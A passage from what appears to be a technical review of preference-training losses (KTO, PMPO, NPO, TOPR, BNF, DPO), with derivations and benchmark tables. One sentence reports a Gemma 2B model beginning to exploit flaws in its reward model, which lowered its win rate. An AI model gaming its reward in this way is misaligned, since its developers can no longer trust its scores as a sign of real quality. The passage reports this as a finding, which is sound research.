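| | RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| MIX-14K | KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| | DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| | RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| | DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| | SimPO | 6.6 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 15.9 |

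On UF-G, RDRO had the highest average on every model, and its lead over both other methods was statistically significant on the two Llama models. On MIX-14K, RDRO and DDRO scored about the same, which Takahashi and colleagues link to the presence of both answers to each prompt.

Whether RDRO beats DPO depends on the model family. DPO clearly won on both Qwen models, by 12.4 to 8.8 on the 3B model. RDRO won on Llama 3B, by 12.7 to 10.1, and narrowly on Llama 8B. Without AlpacaEval scores for the untrained models, we cannot tell whether DPO helped Qwen more than RDRO did or whether one of the methods harmed a model.

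Every method used a learning rate of 5e-7, a tenth of the rate recommended in the KTO paper, and trained for one pass over the data, or little more than 100 steps. This may explain why KTO trailed DDRO on both Llama models with UF-G but led it on AlpacaEval in Higuchi and Suzuki's tests, although the models and the judge also differed. But too little training cannot explain all the results. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, Llama 8B scored 19.0 per cent after KTO training on UF-G and 66.8 per cent after training on MIX-14K. Both runs started from the same model, so at least one changed it a great deal. With RDRO, the scores on the same two datasets were 70.1 and 69.4 per cent.

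The results depended little on α. On UF-G, RDRO beat DDRO at every value that Takahashi and colleagues tried, and on MIX-14K it stayed close to DDRO. Developers can therefore use a rough estimate of α, at least on these datasets. Each run used one α for all prompts, so the experiment did not test whether a separate value for each prompt would improve the results.

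## Training on only good or only bad answers

KTO, BCO, DDRO and RDRO are all designed for a mixture of good and bad answers, but some datasets contain only one kind. A support team might save only the answers customers complained about, or a developer might keep only the programs that passed a test. Training on good answers alone is stable, but the model learns nothing from its mistakes. Training on bad answers alone makes them less likely but doesn't specify which answers should become more likely instead.

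### Good answers only

The simplest approach is filtered fine-tuning. The model writes many answers, developers discard the bad ones, and SFT raises the log-likelihood of the rest. If the answers have scores, developers can give each one a weight $w \ge 0$ and minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

This weighted maximum likelihood is filtered fine-tuning when good answers have a weight of 1 and bad ones 0. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) places STaR, ReST and ReST-EM, which train models on their own solutions, in this family.

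No log-likelihood can rise above zero, so the loss has a lower limit and cannot cause the collapse seen with the naive loss. In the earlier example, the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If A and B are good and C is bad, the loss is lowest at probabilities of 0.625, 0.375 and 0.

A real model may not reach this outcome, because training on the good answers A and B can also make similar bad answers, such as C, more likely, as Hong and colleagues found with OPT-350M. A dataset of only good answers doesn't show whether C is missing because it was bad or because the model never wrote it, so nothing in the data corrects the increase.

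Filtering also discards most of a model's attempts at hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, 16 attempts have only a 15 per cent chance of including a correct solution. Le Roux and colleagues tested the effect of filtering with Llama 3 8B, sampling 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. Training on only the correct solutions was stable but reached substantially lower accuracy than their method, which also uses the incorrect ones. They attribute the difference to test questions for which the model found few or no correct solutions.

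### Deriving a loss for bad answers

Preference-based MPO (PMPO) can train on answers labelled good or answers labelled bad. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, by Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues at Google DeepMind, derives the method from expectation-maximisation, which alternates between finding a target distribution and fitting a model to it.

The goal is to maximise the probability that the policy's answer is good. For any distribution $q$ over answers, the logarithm of this probability splits into two terms:

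$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[p(\text{good} \mid x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,p(\text{good} \mid x,y)}{q(y \mid x)}\right] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, \text{good})\big)$$

Here $\pi(\cdot \mid x, \text{good})$ is the policy's distribution after filtering out bad answers. The KL divergence is never negative, so the first term is a lower bound on the left side. The first step holds the policy at the reference model and chooses the $q$ that makes the KL divergence zero:

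$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,p(\text{good} \mid x,y)}{1 - b(x)}$$

where $b(x)$ is the share of the reference model's answers to the prompt that are bad. DDRO and RDRO aim for the same filtered distribution. The second step holds $q$ fixed and raises the lower bound, which depends on the policy only through $\mathbb{E}_q[\log \pi_\theta]$. With good-or-bad labels, this is filtered fine-tuning again.

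To bring in bad answers, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace $p(\text{good})$ with $1 - p(\text{bad})$. The average log-likelihood becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log \pi_\theta] = \frac{1}{1-b(x)}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\log \pi_\theta] - b(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\log \pi_\theta]\Big)$$

The average over the reference model's answers equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ plus a constant. Dividing by $b(x)/(1-b(x))$ gives an objective that needs no good labels:

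$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{bad}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\log \pi_\theta] - \frac{1}{b(x)}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The KL term stands in for the missing good answers. It pulls the policy towards everything the reference model writes, and the first term subtracts the bad part. Since $b(x)$ is usually unknown, PMPO replaces $1/b(x)$ with a constant β. The full objective mixes both kinds of label, with α setting the share of the good ones:

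$$\mathcal{J} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\log \pi_\theta] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\log \pi_\theta] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

In the three-answer example, C makes up a fifth of the reference model's answers, so the correct β for bad-only training is 5. The table shows the results of training with other values of β if the updates act directly on the logits.

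| β | A (good) | B (good) | C (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 10, the policy keeps about half of C's probability. At β = 2, it removes C but lowers C's logit for as long as training continues. Without the KL term, the policy also loses B, because A starts out more likely and gains probability faster.

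RLHF's KL penalty averages over the policy's answers, whereas PMPO's averages over the reference model's. PMPO's penalty is therefore large when the policy no longer gives answers that the reference model often gives. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) compares these two directions of KL in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Models trained with RLHF's direction, or with no KL term, could still solve only about 85 per cent of the problems they had solved before. PMPO's direction preserved the variety of solutions and improved accuracy.

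### How PMPO performed

Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 500,000 prompts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. The top two counted as good and the bottom two as bad, so each label depended on the other answers to the same prompt, unlike a user's thumbs-down.

The model learned from good answers alone and from bad answers alone, but it learned fastest from both. The version trained on both was competitive with DPO, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the untrained model. Its win rate later dropped as it began to exploit flaws in the reward model, which it did sooner than the other two versions.

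Exactly half of the answers were bad, so the correct β for bad-only training was 2, the paper's default for this case. At that value, the bad-only and good-only objectives are the same on average. The result supports the derivation but does not show that bad labels contain information that good labels lack.

Bad-only training was unstable unless β was greater than 1 − α, which is 1 when there are no good labels. On simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk, removing the KL term quickly led to collapse. Good-only training worked about equally well at every β from 0 to 2. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar threshold for policies that draw continuous actions from a bell curve. When negative updates outweigh positive ones, such a policy has a stable solution only if the pull towards the reference model is stronger than the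 difference between them.

A robot-stacking experiment used data closer to the single-sample setting, with at most one labelled action per situation. A learned value function labelled 40,000 of the 140,000 recorded episodes. Imitating all the episodes replaced the KL term.

| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all episodes | 24 |
| Good actions only | 27 |
| Good actions and imitation | 26 |
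| Bad actions and imitation | 77 |
| Good actions, bad actions and imitation | 93 |

Bad labels helped far more than good ones here because the unlabelled episodes already contained plenty of good behaviour mixed with bad. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make this effect strong and that it may be weaker in more natural settings.

### Negative Preference Optimization

PMPO relies on a pull towards the reference model. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues designed to make models forget unwanted material, relies instead on a push that fades as a bad answer becomes less likely. Its loss is the rejected half of DPO's:

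$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log \sigma(-\beta\rho)\big]$$

Gradient ascent lowers the log-likelihood of bad answers. The gradient here is the same but multiplied by a weight, 2σ(βρ), which is 1 at the start of training, when the log-ratio ρ is 0.

Suppose β is 0.1 and an update at full weight lowers the log-ratio by 1. Gradient ascent then reaches a log-ratio of −50 in 50 steps and −100 in 100. NPO takes about 760 steps to reach −50 and about 110,000 to reach −100. This matches the exponential slowdown that Zhang and colleagues proved.

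NPO slows the collapse, but its loss still doesn't determine what the model should write instead. Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark in which Llama 2 7B must forget some of 200 fictitious authors and end up resembling a model that was never trained on them. When the model had to forget 5 per cent of the authors, only versions of NPO passed a statistical test of this resemblance. At 10 per cent, the only version that passed also fine-tuned the model on the authors it was meant to remember.

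Up to a point, giving this extra fine-tuning more weight improved both forgetting and general performance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. With the weights tuned, combining the two worked even when the model had to forget 90 per cent of the authors.

### Tapered off-policy REINFORCE

REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-likelihood by the answer's reward. With rewards of +1 and −1, it works well on answers the policy has just generated, because a bad answer seldom appears again once it has become unlikely. In a fixed dataset, the same answer keeps appearing with a weight of 1, however unlikely it has become, and REINFORCE becomes the naive loss.

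Tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR) corrects this by multiplying the push on each bad answer by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, up to a maximum of 1. If the reference model wrote the data, the update is

$$\nabla \mathcal{J}_{\text{TOPR}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}_{\text{good}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \mathbb{1}_{\text{bad}}\,\min(1, e^{\rho})\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

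where each indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for answers with that label and 0 for the rest. A bad answer that has become half as likely gets half the push. Good answers keep their full weight, as in SFT, so the policy can recover one that has lost probability. The table compares the weights on a bad answer.

| Log-ratio of the bad answer | Naive loss | NPO, β = 0.1 | TOPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
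| −2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| −10 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.00005 |
| −50 | 1 | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻²² |

TOPR reduces the weight on bad answers much sooner than NPO does. A 200-token answer reaches a log-ratio of −2 when each token becomes 1 per cent less likely. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective has an upper limit if the weight on bad answers can fall to zero. If the weight has any positive minimum, the policy can keep improving the objective by pushing the probability of bad answers towards zero.

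On GSM8K, naive REINFORCE improved Llama 3 8B at first, but by the end of training most of its answers were degenerate. DPO remained stable, and TOPR reached higher accuracy without a KL penalty. TOPR also nearly doubled the model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

The usual alternative to training on only good or only bad answers is to lower the baseline that REINFORCE subtracts from each reward. With a baseline of −0.5, rewards of +1 and −1 become +1.5 and −0.5, so good answers count three times as much as bad ones. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, tune the baseline to move between reinforcement learning and SFT. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that lowering the baseline amounts to adding SFT on the whole dataset.

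PMPO's KL term has the same effect, because it raises the average log-likelihood of the reference model's answers. But full protection stops training from lowering the probability of bad answers. With a baseline of −1, their reward after subtracting the baseline is zero, so training reduces to filtered fine-tuning on the good answers. TOPR avoids this by weakening the downward push separately for each bad answer.

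Huo and colleagues argue that training should push down a bad answer's likelihood at full strength while the answer is still fairly likely. Their method weakens the push only after the answer's log-likelihood falls below a set threshold, so that training keeps the useful early corrections.

### Learning from mistakes in reasoning

Wrong answers are easy to collect in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. Researchers often evaluate models on these tasks with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and a model needs varied solutions to score well at large *k*.

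Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH. At each step the model wrote eight new solutions per problem, and the researchers updated it only on the correct ones or only on the wrong ones. They also tried using both, with correct solutions weighted a tenth as much as wrong ones.

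| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Weighted mix | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training on wrong solutions alone raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points without reducing pass@256. Training on correct solutions alone raised accuracy almost as much but lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. The model's entropy, which measures how varied its token choices are, fell sharply with correct-only training and stayed close to its original level with wrong-only training. The AIME differences at pass@256 are less reliable because the test has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

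Zhu and colleagues found that this training worked better without a KL term. It used new solutions at each step, so the model stopped receiving updates against mistakes it no longer made. Performance still declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on only wrong answers. The weighted mix did not cause this decline.

The model must also already be able to solve the problems. Qwen3-4B scores 94.5 per cent on MATH in its "thinking" mode. Training its ordinary mode on wrong solutions alone raised that mode's accuracy to 94.0 per cent, while training on correct solutions alone did not improve it. The study tested only Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics, so weaker models may benefit less.

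*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks where only the bad labels are trustworthy. For example, a program that fails a public test is certainly wrong, but one that passes may still have bugs. Of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed the public tests, 21 per cent were wrong on the CodeContests benchmark and 65 per cent on TACO.

Their method, NOPO, applies the NPO loss to rejected answers and multiplies it by the fraction of the prompt's 16 answers that passed. If four passed, the weight is 0.25. If none passed, NOPO skips the prompt, because nothing indicates where the probability should go. NOPO never trains on passing answers, but it needs several answers per prompt, so it is not strictly a single-sample method. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, with a weighted mix like that of Zhu and colleagues.

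| Training | CodeContests pass@1 | CodeContests pass@512 | LiveCodeBench pass@1 | LiveCodeBench pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 41.7 |
| Weighted mix | 22.4 | 63.6 | 26.2 | 48.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 50.9 |

Given 512 attempts, NOPO solved many more problems than GRPO, but it hardly changed first-attempt accuracy. GRPO, which rewards every program that passes the public tests, raised first-attempt accuracy on CodeContests by 12 points. The "good" labels therefore helped first-attempt accuracy even though a fifth of them were wrong. Training on only wrong answers achieved near-equal accuracy on MATH, but not on these programming tasks.

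### When one kind of label is enough

Training on only good answers is enough when the model already produces them fairly often and developers care mainly about the first answer. It is a poor choice when users will sample many answers and choose among them, or when the model succeeds so rarely that filtering leaves little to train on.

Whether a model can learn from bad answers alone depends mostly on where those answers come from. It can work for a few hundred steps if the policy keeps generating new answers and a checker keeps labelling them. A fixed log of complaints is riskier because the model trains on the same answers in every pass. Developers then need a KL term like PMPO's, or they need to weaken the push against each answer as it becomes less likely and mix in some ordinary text to preserve the model's other abilities. In either case, the reference model must already give good answers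 a reasonable probability.

The labels must also cover enough of the mistakes. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Xu and colleagues had the model check its own solutions. About 96 per cent of Qwen3-4B's rejections were correct, but it caught only one wrong solution in eight. NOPO raised pass@16 there by only 1.6 points, compared with 9.3 on CodeContests.

Even a small contribution from good answers helps. Le Roux and colleagues varied the total weight of good answers in TOPR from 1 to 100 per cent on GSM8K and MATH. Accuracy peaked around 10 to 20 per cent and fell towards both extremes.

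## The bidirectional negative feedback loss

Tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR) weakens the push against a bad answer as the whole answer becomes unlikely. The bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss does this separately for each token and applies the same rule to good answers. Mao and colleagues wanted a loss as simple as that of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that could also train a model on bad answers without causing it to collapse. BNF keeps the form of the SFT loss and changes only its target.

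### A target that moves with the policy

SFT minimises cross-entropy, which measures how poorly the policy's token probabilities match a target distribution. At each position, the SFT target gives a probability of 1 to the observed token, the one that appears in the training answer, and 0 to every other token. BNF replaces this with a target $f$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BNF}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\ell(y)}{|y|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} f_i(t)\,\log \pi_\theta(t \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

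The label $\ell(y)$ is +1 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $i$ runs over its positions and $t$ over the vocabulary. Let π be the policy's probability for the observed token at one position, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's. The target is

$$f(\text{observed}) = \min\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}},\,1\right), \qquad f(t) = \frac{1 - f(\text{observed})}{1-\pi}\;\pi(t) \;\text{ for any other token}$$

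When the observed token is at least as likely as under the reference model, the target distribution is the same as in SFT. When it is less likely, its target probability falls with its current probability. The other tokens share the remainder in proportion to their current probabilities, so the target distribution always sums to one. Training recalculates this distribution at every step but treats it as a constant, so no gradient passes through it.

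Suppose the observed token is "no" and the reference model gave it a probability of 0.5. Training has since lowered this to 0.1.

| Token | Policy | SFT target | BNF target | BNF target minus policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "no" (observed) | 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| "yes" | 0.60 | 0 | 0.53 | −0.07 |
| "maybe" | 0.30 | 0 | 0.27 | −0.03 |

If the answer is good, a training step of size 1 changes each logit by the amount in the last column, divided by the answer's length. If it is bad, the negative label reverses the signs, and training moves the policy away from the target. The logit of "no" then falls by 0.10. As the probability of "no" approaches zero, its target does too, so each step lowers its logit by less.

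### The gradient on the logits

Raising the logit $z_t$ by a small amount changes $\log \pi(t)$ at a rate of $1 - \pi(t)$ and the log-probability of every other token at a rate of $-\pi(t)$. Because the target sums to one, the gradient at one position simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{BNF}}}{\partial z_t} = \frac{\ell(y)}{|y|}\,\big(\pi(t) - f(t)\big)$$

Leaving out the length, the size of this gradient for the observed token is

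$$\begin{cases} 1-\pi & \text{if } \pi \ge \pi_{\text{ref}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - \pi = \pi\,\dfrac{1-\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} & \text{if } \pi < \pi_{\text{ref}} \end{cases}$$

Both expressions equal $1-\pi_{\text{ref}}$ when π equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The gradient is largest there and falls linearly on either side, which gives the loss its name. The table shows the gradient's size for $\pi_{\text{ref}} = 0.5$, next to that of the plain log-likelihood gradient used by the naive loss.

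| Probability of the observed token | Plain log-likelihood | BNF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

When a bad token has fallen to 0.1, BNF pushes against it with a ninth of the force of plain log-likelihood. The difference grows as training continues. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a step size of 0.01, lowering a bad token's probability from 0.5 takes roughly this many updates:

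| Probability reached | Plain log-likelihood | BNF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 154 | 510 |
| 0.01 | 279 | 5,130 |
| 0.001 | 395 | 50,200 |

Each further tenfold reduction in the token's probability takes about ten times as many updates with BNF, but only about 120 more with plain log-likelihood. Under BNF, the token's log-probability therefore falls with the logarithm of the number of updates. Zhang and colleagues proved the same slow rate for Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) in a simple classifier.

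Unlike BNF, the naive loss has no lower limit, because it minimises log π for a bad token, which falls without bound as π approaches zero. Below the reference probability, BNF's gradient is a constant multiple of the gradient of $-\log(1-\pi)$, and $-\log(1-\pi)$ cannot fall below zero. Training therefore cannot keep lowering the BNF loss by pushing a bad token's probability towards zero.

### BNF as a weight on each token

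BNF's gradient is the ordinary log-likelihood gradient multiplied by a weight for each token:

$$w = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}/(1-\pi_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

The fraction divides the odds of the observed token under the policy by its odds under the reference model. If the token's probability is 0.1 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference model, the odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, so the weight is about 0.11. Multiplying this by the plain gradient of 0.9 gives the 0.1 in the table.

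Developers can therefore implement BNF by weighting the observed tokens, without calculating a target for the whole vocabulary. The sample code from Mao and colleagues does calculate the full target. It also omits the loss formula's minus sign, so minimising the code's output would train the model towards bad answers unless the developer reverses the sign.

This weight uses odds because a share of the target goes to the other tokens. If that share were zero, the weight would be the ratio of probabilities, $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, capped at 1. Mao and colleagues point out that the gradient would then peak at a probability of 0.5 instead of at the reference probability.

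This matters for tokens to which the reference model already assigns a high probability. If a bad token has a reference probability of 0.9, the simpler version's push grows from 0.10 to 0.28 as the token's probability falls to 0.5, while BNF's push shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06. For tokens with a reference probability below 0.5, the simpler version's push also weakens from the start, so it has no peak at 0.5.

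### A pair that differs in one token

In the earlier example of two solutions that differ in one token, suppose the reference model gave both tokens a probability of 0.4. When the policy gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05, DPO's weight has fallen by only about a seventh.

BNF treats the two solutions as separate records. At the start, the good record lowers the wrong token's logit by 0.4 and the bad record lowers it by 0.6, for a total of 1.0 before dividing by length. At the current probabilities, the reductions are 0.05 and 0.075, so the total has fallen to an eighth of its original value. BNF also doesn't need a β that suits both near-duplicates and very different answers.

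Because the loss divides by length, its net effect on the shared opening of such pairs depends on how long each solution is. If both solutions have the same length, the upward and downward pushes on the opening cancel, as in DPO. If the good solution has 100 tokens and the bad one 200, the upward push is twice as strong as the downward one. Dividing by length also makes the push against a mistake in a 200-token answer a tenth as strong as it would be in a 20-token answer.

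### Good tokens that lose probability

The size of the gradient doesn't depend on the label. When a good token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, the gradient that raises it again has a size of only 0.1, compared with 0.9 in SFT. In the two-token vocabulary, a good token that has fallen to 0.01 needs about 5,130 updates to return to 0.5, compared with 279 in SFT.

Every token starts at its reference probability, so BNF initially trains on good answers exactly as SFT does. Even a token with a reference probability of 0.001 gets a pull of 0.999. The weakness appears only if updates from other records lower a good token's probability, as can happen when a wrong solution contains similar steps.

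Tokens that the reference model was sure of are the most vulnerable, because their odds change quickly. If a good token's probability slips from 0.99 to 0.90, its odds fall from 99 to 9, and BNF pulls on it with a force of 0.009, compared with 0.1 under SFT. Worked solutions contain many near-certain tokens, such as the digits of a sum that the model has already set up.

Mao and colleagues justify the weaker gradient by saying that an example is outdated once its probability is far below the reference level. This makes sense for a bad answer, since the model has already learned to avoid it. But if a good answer has become unlikely, the model still needs to relearn it.

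Le Roux and colleagues provide the closest experimental evidence. They compared TOPR, which always gives good answers their full weight, with truncated importance sampling, which reduces the weight of any answer that has become less likely, whether good or bad. When good answers had little total weight in the training data, the model lowered the probability of most of its training solutions, including correct ones. The model recovered with TOPR but not with truncated importance sampling.

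When good answers had more weight, the two methods performed almost identically, with truncated importance sampling reaching a slightly higher peak accuracy. The test also exaggerates the danger for BNF, because a weight based on a whole answer's probability falls much faster than a weight for each token.

Developers could avoid the problem by using the SFT target for good answers and the BNF target only for bad ones. But a bad answer mislabelled as good would keep its full influence on training, which KTO avoids because its weight fades. Mao and colleagues did not test BNF with separate rules for good and bad answers.

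### How seven losses treat a bad answer

The table shows the factor by which each loss multiplies the log-likelihood gradient of a bad answer. The last three columns give this factor as a share of its value at the start of training, when the log-ratio ρ is 0. These values are for β = 0.1, with KTO's $z_0$ and BCO's δ set to 0 and a reference probability of 0.5 for every token.

| Loss | Weight on a bad answer | ρ = −2 | ρ = −10 | ρ = −50 |
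|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-likelihood | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KTO | $\lambda_U\beta\,\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, with $u=\beta(\rho-z_0)$ | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| BCO | $\beta\,\sigma(\beta\rho-\delta)$ | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| NPO | $2\,\sigma(\beta\rho)$ | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| RDRO | $(1-\alpha)\,\sigma(\rho)$ | 0.24 | 0.00009 | 4 × 10⁻²² |
| TOPR | $\min(1, e^{\rho})$ | 0.14 | 0.00005 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
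| BNF, answer of one token | $w$ | 0.07 | 0.00002 | 1 × 10⁻²² |
| BNF, fall spread evenly over 100 tokens | $w$ for each token | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.44 |

BCO and NPO have the same values only because δ is 0 here. As training lowers the average reward, δ can become negative and restore some of BCO's weight. When δ is −1, an answer with a log-ratio of −10 has the same weight as at the start. The first version of BCO, which Jung and colleagues released in April 2024, also multiplied the weight by an estimate of how typical the prompt was of the thumbs-up records. This factor doesn't change as the answer becomes less likely.

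The last two rows differ because BNF doesn't use the log-ratio of the whole answer. A fall of 10 in that log-ratio is enormous for a single token, but over 100 tokens it lowers each token's probability only from 0.50 to 0.45. In both cases, RDRO and TOPR have almost stopped lowering the answer's probability, whereas BNF doesn't stop just because an answer is long.

The disadvantage appears when a bad answer contains only one mistake. Suppose a 200-token solution has one wrong token, and training has lowered that token's probability from 0.5 to 0.01 without affecting the rest. TOPR's weight falls to 0.02 for the entire solution. BNF's weight falls to 0.01 for the wrong token but stays at 1 for the other 199, so training continues to lower the probability of steps that may be correct. With β at 0.1, KTO's weight would still be 96 per cent of its starting value for every token.

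KTO's weight also shrinks in both directions, but it depends on the log-ratio of the whole answer. If a bad answer becomes much more likely, KTO gradually stops correcting it, but BNF's weight stays at 1 for any token above its reference probability. The gradient still shrinks as that token's probability approaches 1, but this comes from the softmax, which affects every loss in the table.

KTO and BNF are also the only losses in the table that weaken their pull on a good answer as it becomes unlikely.

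### Hyper-parameters and fixed choices

Mao and colleagues say that BNF has no extra hyper-parameters, and its formula does lack DPO's β, SimPO's margin γ and the weight on an added fine-tuning term. They still searched over three batch sizes and four learning rates, and chose a batch size of 128 for all three models and learning rates of 5e-7 for Mistral 7B, 6e-7 for Llama 3 8B and 8e-7 for Gemma 2 9B. On Llama 3, one run took 30 GPU hours and their experiments took 600 in total, the equivalent of 20 runs.

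The learning rate also controls a trade-off that developers using DPO can adjust with β. When Mao and colleagues raised it from 4e-7 to 6e-7 on Llama 3, the length-controlled win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of real user queries, rose from 51.6 to 54.8 per cent. Accuracy on CRUX, a test of reasoning about code, fell from 38.0 to 35.4 per cent. The researchers describe BNF as stable across learning rates, but the highest rate in this test was only 1.5 times the lowest.

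Several other settings are fixed in the formula:

- **The cap.** BNF starts to reduce a token's weight as soon as its probability drops below the reference level. A cap at half that level would keep the full push for longer.
- **The speed of the fade.** The weight is proportional to the odds. NPO's β, by contrast, acts as an exponent on the probability ratio and lets developers choose how quickly the weight falls.
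- **The balance of labels.** Good and bad answers count equally. With ten bad answers for each good one, the bad answers would have ten times the total weight unless developers added a correction such as KTO's $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$.

Le Roux and colleagues treat such choices as adjustable. Their general method sets lower and upper limits on the weight of good answers, and separate limits for bad answers. SFT, the naive loss, truncated importance sampling and TOPR are all special cases. BNF corresponds to limits of 0 and 1 for both kinds of answer, applied to each token's odds. TOPR uses the same limits for bad answers but sets both limits for good answers to 1.

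Fixed settings save tuning only if they work across models and datasets. Mao and colleagues tested BNF on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where it roughly matched the best pairwise methods on chat benchmarks. They are unsure whether it would remain stable at 30 billion parameters or more, and suggest that adding a pairwise term might improve its performance and stability.

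## What training does to log-likelihoods and logits

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. It can therefore decrease while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer loses probability faster. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an extreme case in which GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, was trained on the same 100 pairs of assistant dialogues for 1,000 passes. The table gives average log-likelihoods.

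| Pass | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap grew elevenfold, as the loss encourages. Over the same period, the log-likelihood of the chosen answers fell by 61 on average. A drop of that size makes the model more than 10²⁶ times less likely to write an answer.

### Where the probability goes

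Training can make both the chosen and rejected answers less likely, an effect that *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named likelihood displacement. Because probabilities sum to one, other answers must then become more likely. The paper calls the displacement benign if those answers are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

To find the simplest case, they trained three models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

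| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of "no"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
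| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

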